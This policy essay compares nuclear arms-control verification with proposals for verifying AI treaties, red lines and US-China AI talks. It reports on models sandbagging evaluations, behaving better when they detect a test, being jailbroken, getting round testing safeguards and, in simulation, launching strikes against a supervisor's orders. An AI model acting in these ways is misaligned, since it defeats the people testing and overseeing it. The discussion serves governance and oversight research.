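*Verifying International Agreements on AI* arranges the main methods in six layers. Each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, and using several would protect against the failure of one. The table combines the assessment in that paper with lead times from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and with work done in 2026.

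| Layer | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | 2 to 5 years to design new chips and replace enough old ones | Both sides must trust the chips and their suppliers |
| Network taps and similar devices | 1 to 3 years to add secure devices to existing servers; early pilots under way | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of work | Power method tested in simulation; no jointly trusted data centre yet | Owners may be able to falsify the work that inspectors re-run |
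| Whistleblower programmes | Could start now | Those who know may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Could start now | People may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | In use already | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that depend on people are ready to use, but like satellites, they have trouble detecting small runs. A site with 290,000 chips needs many builders, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might reveal it, while a run on 290 chips needs only a few people. The report predicts that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress on them.

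Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about the work done in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that states can train models across many small sites, that training methods improve quickly and that the agreement covers even secret military work. Their estimate is still a forecast about a system nobody has built, and several of them work on developing verification methods.

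American and Chinese researchers were more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026). The paper discusses three approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It says that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. The joint authorship is evidence that specialists from both countries can discuss the subject in some detail, but not that either government would accept the methods.

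Some prototypes now exist. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat these methods, and publishes both failures and successes. That is a better test than a company could give its own product. But a rack is very small compared with a data centre of 29,000 chips, and Amodo's account of the two projects includes no results.

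### What inspectors would learn

Khrushchev refused inspections in 1963 because he thought the inspectors would spy. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security. If no method does both, the states keep arming even though an agreement would leave them better off.

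The technology affects how hard detection is. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that civilian uses complicate arms control because they limit the information that states can get and share. Daley illustrates this with their comparison of missiles and biology. Missile silos are large, fixed and recognizable, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector checking it may see valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons.

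Large AI clusters are as easy to see as missile silos, but like biology plants, they host a mix of work. An inspector checking whether a training run had stayed below a threshold might also learn how fast the country could mobilise its computers, which sites worked for the military and how a leading company trained its models.

#### Daley's argument

Better monitoring technology lets states learn more from less intrusive measurements, which should ease this conflict, but Daley argued in August 2026 that it can also make agreement harder. Software that detects a prohibited run in a stream of data can also find other information there. Reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better software.

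A government that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the original fear. Daley concludes, "A technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement."

His argument is plausible, but he gives no example of an agreement that failed because monitoring had improved. The history of the test ban supports parts of it. Seismologists could identify most underground tests by about 1970, and opponents of a comprehensive ban then concentrated on very small or muffled explosions. Better instruments had led opponents to set a higher standard for detection.

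Khrushchev accepted automatic seismic stations more readily than foreign inspectors, so in that case a less intrusive technology made him willing to offer more. The idea that better instruments make governments more afraid of spying has less support.

Cryptography might do the same for AI. Dong points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or training data. Daley accepts that such a proof can limit what it reveals by itself. But an intelligence agency could combine the result with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, and no proof can limit what the agency learns from the combination. He therefore thinks some leakage is unavoidable, and designers should measure it and let the inspected state see exactly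 which data left the building.

Governments have agreed to reveal sensitive information before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. These precedents are encouraging but not quite equivalent, because an inspector who copied a model's parameters would have the model itself, not just knowledge of where it is.

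### Detection in time

The test-ban experts could accept instruments that took days or weeks to confirm an atmospheric test. A country that tested in secret learned something about its design, but it still had to build and deploy the weapon, which gave other countries time to respond. A training run, however, produces the finished model, which people can then copy.

A trained model can be copied quickly. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 trillion bytes. Cankaya and colleagues give 100 gigabits a second as the typical speed of a connection at the edge of a data centre. Such a connection could send the model elsewhere in under three minutes. Inspectors who arrived the next day could switch off the computers that trained it, but they would have no good way to show that all the copies were gone. Daley says that a system which finds a run only after this point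 "provides information, not a warning".

The largest runs would leave plenty of time for detection, because satellites could find the site during its construction and the run itself would last for months. Runs at lower thresholds would need less equipment and less time. The data centre with 29,000 chips, built for legal work, could do 10²⁴ operations in a single day if its engineers could divide the training among that many chips. Inspectors who visited once a month would almost certainly miss such a run. A power meter might detect it, but somebody would have to act on the reading within hours, leaving no time to argue about whether it was a false alarm.

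Late detection would still have some value. A government that expected to be caught eventually might decide not to cheat, and network taps could keep the model inside the building while the parties investigated. Daley wants continuous monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance.

Nuclear inspectors had extra time to find secret weapons programmes because making a weapon took years. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear monitoring systems. An earlier system repeatedly failed to find secret nuclear facilities, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. But because of the extra time, every one of those programmes ended or came to light before it had produced a weapon.

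### Could a research programme close the gaps?

Optimists reply that nuclear verification also looked inadequate at first. The strongest verification systems all replaced weaker ones. Inspectors began with research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the two superpowers allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* argues that AI could follow the same route, starting with a limited system that governments could expand when they wanted to. Its rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI chips would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections, if the rules cover only large-scale training and researchers develop affordable ways to protect secrets.

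*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for research into tamper-proof enclosures for servers, small data centres that two rivals could both guard, and better ways to predict how much power a given computing workload should use. It suggests that government research agencies and philanthropists fund this research and that intelligence services try to defeat the resulting tools. In July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

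AI researchers would have one advantage over the seismologists of Project Vela, who had to wait for someone to explode a nuclear device. Anyone with a cluster of chips can train a model and record the instrument readings as often as they like. Daley suggests that laboratories, chip makers and government agencies from several countries test methods in short cycles, unofficially at first if necessary, before governments commit to a position. They would measure how quickly each method gives a warning and what else it reveals. The Hardtack II dispute of 1959 suggests that testing early is sensible, because by then each government had a position to defend.

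Unlike seismic waves, the signals produced by AI training keep changing, so a power meter that can detect today's training may not detect training that uses the methods of 2030. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, and that AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful result in advance. Chips and electricity can be measured physically, but those measurements only indicate how much work a computer is doing.

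The amount of computation needed to train a given model is also falling. If training efficiency improved threefold a year during the five-year effort that Harack and colleagues describe, by the end a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 4 × 10²³ operations, which 120 H100s could perform in 100 days. Satellites would not find so few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking chips would still work in principle, because inspectors follow each chip individually, whatever the threshold. But 120 is about six in every million of the AI chips that exist now, so the register would have to be accurate enough for inspectors to notice that they were missing.

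## AI red lines: prohibitions defined by behaviour or capability

A compute cap limits the size of a training run because nobody can measure in advance how dangerous the resulting model will be. Some scientists and campaigners would rather prohibit specific dangerous acts. These red lines are easier to explain to the public than a limit of 10²⁴ operations, but it can be much harder to tell whether someone has crossed one.

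### What the statements would prohibit

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the group that later issued the Venice statement, met in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that should not happen:

- **Replication or improvement:** an AI system can copy or improve itself, or create others at least as able, without explicit human approval and help.
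- **Power seeking:** a system acts to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** a system substantially helps people to design weapons of mass destruction, or violates the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** a system can carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- **Deception:** a system can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

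The rules on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit a system from having these abilities, even if it never uses them. The deception rule also helps regulators enforce the other four, because a system that successfully deceived them would convince them that it had broken no rules.

The group's most recent statement, from an April 2026 meeting in London, focuses on misuse by people. According to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from AIR, an AI institute at Tsinghua University, the scientists warned that non-state groups with limited skills could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. They asked governments to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

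The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two nonprofits, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed this call for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers give ten examples but endorse no particular list. Like the World Economic Forum (2025), they distinguish between unacceptable uses of AI by people and unacceptable behaviours of AI systems. The right-hand column of this table adds where the main evidence of a breach would probably be.

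| Type | Act the example would prohibit | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Giving AI authority over nuclear launches or critical command decisions | Secret command systems |
| Use | Killing with weapons that lack meaningful human control | Weapon software, battlefield records |
| Use | Social scoring and mass surveillance | Government databases |
| Use | Letting AI pass as human without saying so | Users' conversations |
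| Use | Generating child sexual abuse material or manipulating minors | The material, children's conversations |
| Use | Manipulating large populations with AI more persuasive than human experts | Public messages, if someone can trace them |
| Behaviour | Releasing cyberattack agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Victims' computers |
| Behaviour | Deploying AI that helps to develop weapons of mass destruction | Tests of the model |
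| Behaviour | Building AI that can replicate or greatly improve itself without explicit authorisation | Tests, developers' logs |
| Behaviour | Building AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it | Tests, or an actual loss of control |

Other campaigners want to prohibit only the development of superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presented a statement calling for a ban that would last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely, and strong public support for it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, from both the political left and right.

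Two calls in 2026 gave more detail on how governments might do this. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an agreement with other countries. Those countries would use sanctions and export controls against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build it. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, suggests starting with a British ban, followed by a coalition of states.

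### Could an outsider recognise a breach?

A ban on chatbots claiming to be human would be about as easy to verify from abroad as any AI red line. A customer can save a conversation in which a chatbot makes this claim, and a foreign investigator can start a new one. Atmospheric nuclear tests can also be detected from abroad, because their debris drifts across borders. But few governments would regard a rival's dishonest chatbots as a threat to their security.

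AI control of nuclear weapons would be a much greater threat. The United States and China have accepted the principle that humans should decide whether to use these weapons, but the evidence of compliance is inside command systems that neither would show the other. Even an inspector with access to those systems might struggle to apply the rule. For example, if software recommends a launch and an officer has two minutes to object, the government can claim that a human decided.

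Domestic law can cope with this sort of vagueness. The European Union has prohibited certain AI practices since February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that each case must be assessed separately and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the rules mean. But the United States and China are unlikely to accept a common court on a matter of national security.

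Self-replication looks more promising, because copying is a distinct event. A model's parameters have to travel over a network to another computer, so a developer's logs or the network taps proposed for checking training runs might record the transfer. An investigator would still have to find out whether anyone had approved it. Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to keep a service running, and the agent starts a second copy of itself when the first fails. Nobody explicitly approved a copy, so this is strictly a breach, although the engineer may be happy with the result. A rule that caught every such case would produce many accusations over trivial events, much as any trace of radioactive debris that crossed a border was a technical violation of the 1963 treaty.

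For self-improvement, the wording covers too little. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, reports that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A company that told its AI to design a better successor would have explicitly authorised the work, so the *Global Call* example would not apply. Whether the Beijing rule applied would depend on how much people had helped.

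The campaign's organisers closed this gap in September 2026. With other groups, they signed AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) until it can be done safely. The limit would apply no matter who authorised the work. The signatories object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They want a common, independently verified threshold, but do not propose a figure or a way to measure it.

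With superintelligence, the main difficulty is timing. The explanation accompanying the 2025 statement, reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* by thezvi, describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Proving that a system had reached this level would require building and testing it. Miotti adds that it would be able to overpower a country's security institutions, and Browne that it could evade human control. Proof of either ability might come at the same time as the disaster the ban was meant to prevent.

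A workable treaty would therefore have to prohibit something that comes earlier. Miotti would monitor chips and large data centres, but these show only that someone is running a big AI project. In the statement that Gardels reproduces, the Venice scientists suggested the more direct method of setting early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Applying these thresholds requires someone to measure the model's capabilities.

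### Evaluations as the measuring instrument

Researchers measure capabilities with evaluations, in which they give a model tasks or try to provoke it into bad behaviour, and score what it does. To test for self-replication, they might give a model a simulated bank account and network and see whether it can rent a server and start a copy of itself there. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had studied more than 30 leading systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to the law firm CMS's summary in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (CMS, 2026), the institute found that models could underperform on purpose when told to, but found no evidence yet that they did so, or tried to replicate, spontaneously.

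An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because when a model fails at a dangerous task, the testers may not have tried hard enough. The seismologists of 1958 had the reverse problem with first motion, which could prove that an event was an earthquake but never that it was a bomb.

The institute's searches for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules, show how much testers' effort matters. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. If the older model took 10 minutes, the newer one took nearly seven hours. Testers who gave up after an afternoon would have reported finding nothing, even though every system the institute tested was vulnerable to some kind of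 bypass.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss in testing. Suppose a model crosses a red line once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 similar tasks has a 90% chance of finding no violations (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), but in a million real tasks the model would cross the line about 100 times.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report for the UK institute, says that many of the properties that let people catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening.

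Even a clear result can be hard to classify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes an experiment with 12 models in which researchers saw simulated nuclear strikes carried out against a supervisor's orders. Negotiators would have to decide whether a simulated act was a violation, a warning or neither.

A seismometer can also monitor a country from abroad without that country's permission, whereas AI evaluators need access to the model. Browne points out that the British institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Developers themselves use more than fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. An outsider could repeat the monitoring only with the company's internal records. AI Safety Connect and its co-signatories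 therefore want auditors to decide what to test and to publish the results without the company's consent.

The treaty on medium-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks may eventually find a similar way to tell banned AI systems from permitted ones, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* concludes that their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

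The Venice scientists accepted that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. They would require developers of advanced systems to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the design has a low probability of causing harm. This requirement makes sense where a regulator can refuse permission. Under a treaty, though, the United States and China would each have to trust how the other judged its own companies' safety cases.

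### Can unofficial talks give governments something to negotiate?

Defenders of red lines do not expect scientists to write the treaty. The organisers of the *Global Call* leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues", which could narrow the list to a subject that governments can negotiate. The surprise-attack conference of 1958 failed partly because it had no such subject. On the second day of the 2024 Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their list to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Their response is encouraging, but it required nothing of them.

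The organisers also held six workshops in five countries, and report that the same six risks came up independently in each:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

The workshops were not fully independent, since the same campaign convened them. One, a roundtable of 76 experts, also went beyond the six. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) has separate sections on AI control of critical infrastructure and on human rights.

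In 2026 the IDAIS scientists narrowed the list to concentrate on attacks by non-state groups, while the campaigners chose recursive self-improvement. Governments would probably find it easier to negotiate over non-state attacks, because they could act against a common enemy without giving up much themselves. A limit on self-improvement would restrict work that leading companies regard as central to their progress.

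National leaders have started to respond. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases of AI systems circumventing testing safeguards. More than 20 leaders supported mandatory safety tests, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). These are procedures rather than prohibitions on specific acts. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls but wanted practical solutions. AI Safety Connect asked governments to open negotiations on thresholds, three months before the campaign's deadline for an agreement.

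Specialists could still do useful work before then. Most of the red lines have not yet been turned into concrete claims that someone can check. In their paper on verification between the United States and China, Shih and colleagues examine how to turn broad goals for AI into such claims.

A norm can also influence behaviour before anyone can verify compliance. The *Global Call* organisers cite Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own companies to keep the same limits. Both restrictions resemble items on the campaign's list, and no treaty required them. But Anthropic needed no outside verification to know what its own contract said. A norm has less force in a secret state programme, where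 employees who object may be unable to tell anyone.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The organisers also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, negotiated during the Cold War, as proof that rivals can agree despite their distrust. But the convention is weak support for red lines without verification. Equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, so the convention prohibits activities according to their purpose, and it has no inspectorate to check what a laboratory's work is for.

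The R Street Institute recounts that the Soviet Union began its secret biological weapons programme immediately after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and that South Africa and Iraq also turned out to have violated the convention. It contrasts this with Japan's open withdrawal from the naval treaties in 1934, after which the other naval powers could see that the limits no longer bound Japan. Countries that complied with the biological convention did not know there were violations to respond to.

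That history shows that governments will sign a ban even when they cannot check compliance, and that some will break it. The convention may still have led other countries to abandon biological weapons or never start work on them, but R Street does not try to estimate how many.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 also deals with materials that have civilian uses, but it has an inspectorate. According to the *Global Call* organisers, the inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. They could do this because chemical weapons are countable physical objects and governments had declared their stockpiles, whereas under a ban on superintelligence governments would have no stockpile to declare.

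Miotti and Browne argue that governments would have little reason to cheat on a superintelligence ban, because no state has an interest in building something that nobody can control. If every government believed this, a ban might survive weak verification. But a government that trusted its scientists to control superintelligence would expect an enormous advantage from building it, and would have reason to fear that a rival thought the same.

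## US-China AI talks, 2024 to 2026: is there an equivalent of Geneva?

The United States and China have held official talks about AI on and off since May 2024. They have set up a dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary says that their presidents agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. But neither government has announced a joint technical study like the one experts carried out in Geneva in 1958 on how to detect nuclear tests.

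### The official sequence

- 14 May 2024: officials meet in Geneva for the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Both sides call it constructive, according to Xu and Yang (2024), in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*. Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* finds very limited consensus in the Chinese account, and no agreement.
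- 27–28 August 2024: the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, meets China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing. China's press release points to a second round of AI talks, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports.
- May 2026: at a summit in Beijing, Presidents Trump and Xi agree that their governments will hold a dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirms this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
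- 20 September 2026: trade delegations meeting in New York also discuss AI.
- 24–26 September 2026: Xi visits Washington. The two governments establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agree to set up a channel for AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. Trump says they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announces the agreement on military decisions.
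- Mid-December 2026: the presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

The September commitments are the only ones that both governments have published in similar words. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions together. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump prefers "Super Intelligence" as the name for all AI. It says both leaders agreed to use the term, but the Chinese version uses "AI Dialogue".

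The difference is harmless while the two governments are only talking, but it could matter in a treaty, because people who want to ban superintelligence use the word to mean a system that outperforms all humans. The Russian and English texts of the 1958 experts' report caused a similar confusion over seismographs.

Neither text defines an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. At the New York talks, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

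Suppose an AI agent built by an American company breaks into a Chinese power station's computers. Chinese officials would want to know whether someone had ordered the attack. The American government might not know, or might learn about the break-in only from the Chinese. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that a malfunctioning AI system could be mistaken for a deliberate attack. Gromyko had a similar worry in 1958 about meteors on Soviet radar. A fast, credible message would help in such a case, and neither government would need to inspect the other to send one. But a channel for such messages does not limit what either country may build or do.

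Hours before the September talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The Chinese account of the talks doesn't support his claim about China. In that account, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries can jointly prevent its misuse. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The Joint Chiefs of Staff had a similar fear about technical talks in the autumn of 1958.

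Little changed in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi again called for human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

An AI treaty seems unlikely to come out of the Miami summit. The two presidents still have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The presidents could make a bilateral announcement, as they did in Shenzhen.

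### The military statement

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent gave more than one version of the military agreement in a television interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

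A rule requiring human control over every military decision is broader than one covering only the launch of major operations. A warship's defences may shoot down incoming missiles automatically because a person would react too slowly. That would break the first rule but probably not the second.

"Involved" could also mean several things. An officer might approve every target, or approve an operation and let software choose the targets. An officer who only watches a screen and can press a stop button is arguably involved too. So two governments could sincerely accept the rule and still build very different forces.

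Bessent also did not mention any way to check compliance. The evidence would be in command software and military orders, which neither country shows the other. The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 was just as informal, but each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests. If a government let software launch an attack, its rival might find out only after the attack, if at all.

The two governments may follow the rule anyway, because neither wants software to start a war that its leaders did not choose. They had already accepted human control over the use of nuclear weapons, in November 2024. They would be more tempted to cheat if automated forces could defeat forces that waited for human approval. Each government would then have to guess what the other was doing and might prepare for the worst.

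Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he called American AI companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. So the agreement covers one use of AI, and the two countries are still competing to develop the technology.

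### Delegations and mandates compared with 1958

The people in charge of the talks changed between 2024 and 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the earlier talks and brought officials who specialised in AI safety and critical technologies. China's science and industry ministries, its planning commission and its internet regulator played supporting roles. Geopolitechs thinks Washington saw the talks as a specialised way to manage risks, while Beijing saw them more as a way to stabilise relations, like earlier talks on climate.

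In September 2026, the AI talks moved to the trade negotiators. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. This arrangement is closer to China's 2024 view of AI as one part of the wider relationship.

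| | Conference of Experts, 1958 | AI talks, 2024 | AI talks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories and the geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov | Security officials and diplomats | Finance and trade officials, then the presidents |
| Subject | How to detect nuclear tests | AI risks and governance | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Time spent | Seven weeks | One day in Geneva | Part of a round of trade talks, then summit meetings |
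| Result | An agreed report on a detection system | No agreement | A dialogue, a planned incident channel and a statement on military decisions |

Xinhua's account of the New York talks mentions no scientists or engineers, though some may have attended. As a senior finance official, Bessent can take a question straight to the president, an advantage over Fisk, a scientist who could not get a political decision from Washington in 1958. But Bessent can't estimate how often a power meter would miss a training run.

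Linking AI to trade also means that a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt the AI talks, and the trade truce expires in January 2027. In 1963, Harriman and Macmillan avoided this risk by keeping the test ban separate from other disputes.

The bigger difference from 1958 is the breadth of the mandate. The Geneva experts had one technical question to answer, whereas the "risks and benefits" of AI in the US-China mandate include everything from chatbots to cyberweapons, too broad a subject for any group of scientists to settle.

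In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave the dialogue a somewhat clearer purpose, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be useful, but two governments can describe their tests to each other without learning whether the tests give the same results. They could find out through a joint study, in which both teams would test the same model and report where their results differed.

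Governments could also ask a verification question, such as whether a power meter could detect a training run of 10²⁶ operations within a day and how many false alarms it would cause in a year. Both teams could collect readings from a cluster whose workload they knew. Neither government would have to accept a limit beforehand, and the Group of Scientific Experts worked on the same terms. In the mandate, governments should ask for several possible systems, with the cost and errors of each, as Fisk suggested in 1958.

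The US government's reluctance to accept limits on AI does not rule out such a study, since it had not accepted a test ban when it proposed the Conference of Experts. But the Soviet Union had by then announced that it would stop testing, whereas neither the United States nor China has offered to stop any AI activity.

Even with a clear question, each country needs an agency that can do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the governments need bodies that can evaluate models, define thresholds, balance economic interests against security and authorise the next step. Without them, it says, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". This criticism fits the September agreement, which promises no new machinery beyond a dialogue and a channel.

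### What unofficial talks have supplied

Most of the detailed work has come from people who do not speak for their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy hold an unofficial dialogue, and both have published advice for the official one. Both favour a narrow agenda but differ on how to begin it.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that each side share its methods for dealing with a short list of model risks that engineers can treat as technical problems. Tsinghua CISS would start with misuse by nonstate groups, particularly in cyberattacks and biology, where it sees the best chance of early cooperation. It would treat malfunctioning AI systems and wider effects on society as separate topics. The IDAIS scientists now share CISS's priority.

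This work gives governments a subject both sides might agree to discuss, which the surprise-attack experts of 1958 lacked. But it doesn't show that the governments would share sensitive information about that subject. To test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, evaluators have to know a good deal about making one. Officials may not want to give their best tests to a rival, much as the Americans at first kept the decoupling theory secret.

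In October 2025, both delegations to another unofficial dialogue, on the digital economy, reached the broader conclusion that AI poses risks no country can address alone. Their consensus document, published by the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026), also says they thought high-level negotiations involving experts could help in disputes over tariffs, rare earths and market access. The document is useful evidence of goodwill, but its statement about AI is too general to guide a negotiator.

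The November 2026 verification paper by Shih, Song and colleagues is the closest equivalent to the 1958 report. American and Chinese specialists wrote it together, and it is about how to check an agreement rather than whether to have one. But they chose the question themselves, and neither government has to respond to their answer.

They also had no official mandate to exchange secret data, and such an exchange had helped the experts of 1958. A similar exchange on AI might need records from military data centres or leading companies' training runs. Unofficial authors can explain what data would settle a disagreement, but only governments and companies can release that data.

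Some of the official plans resemble the unofficial advice. The Tsinghua scholar quoted by AI Safety in China recommends technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about incidents, and Bessent has described both. This doesn't prove that the advice influenced officials. Berkowitz says some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and officials could have copied it from there.

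The two governments' September texts on AI mention no unofficial dialogue, and the verification paper appeared too late to influence them. The clearest sign of contact is Bessent's November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which had published the consensus document on the digital economy. He spoke about testing methods and incident alerts, but Reuters' report mentions no plan to verify an agreement.

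### The advice on what the talks should seek

Advisers disagree mainly about whether the talks should eventually lead to limits on AI. The R Street Institute, which expects cheating, would continue the talks but limit any agreement to hotlines and voluntary norms. Both governments could do this immediately, and the September agreement is close to it. But a hotline helps after something has gone wrong, and many of the scientists who fear superintelligence think that would be too late.

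Brookings leaves more room for later limits. It proposes that the two sides exchange practices now and discuss red lines or restrictions on releasing models only after rebuilding some trust. It would also keep these exchanges separate from talks about export controls and international regulation. The governments have done nearly the opposite by assigning AI to the officials who handle tariffs. Separation would protect the technical work from trade disputes, but it would also remove a possible source of leverage, since China wants better access to American chips.

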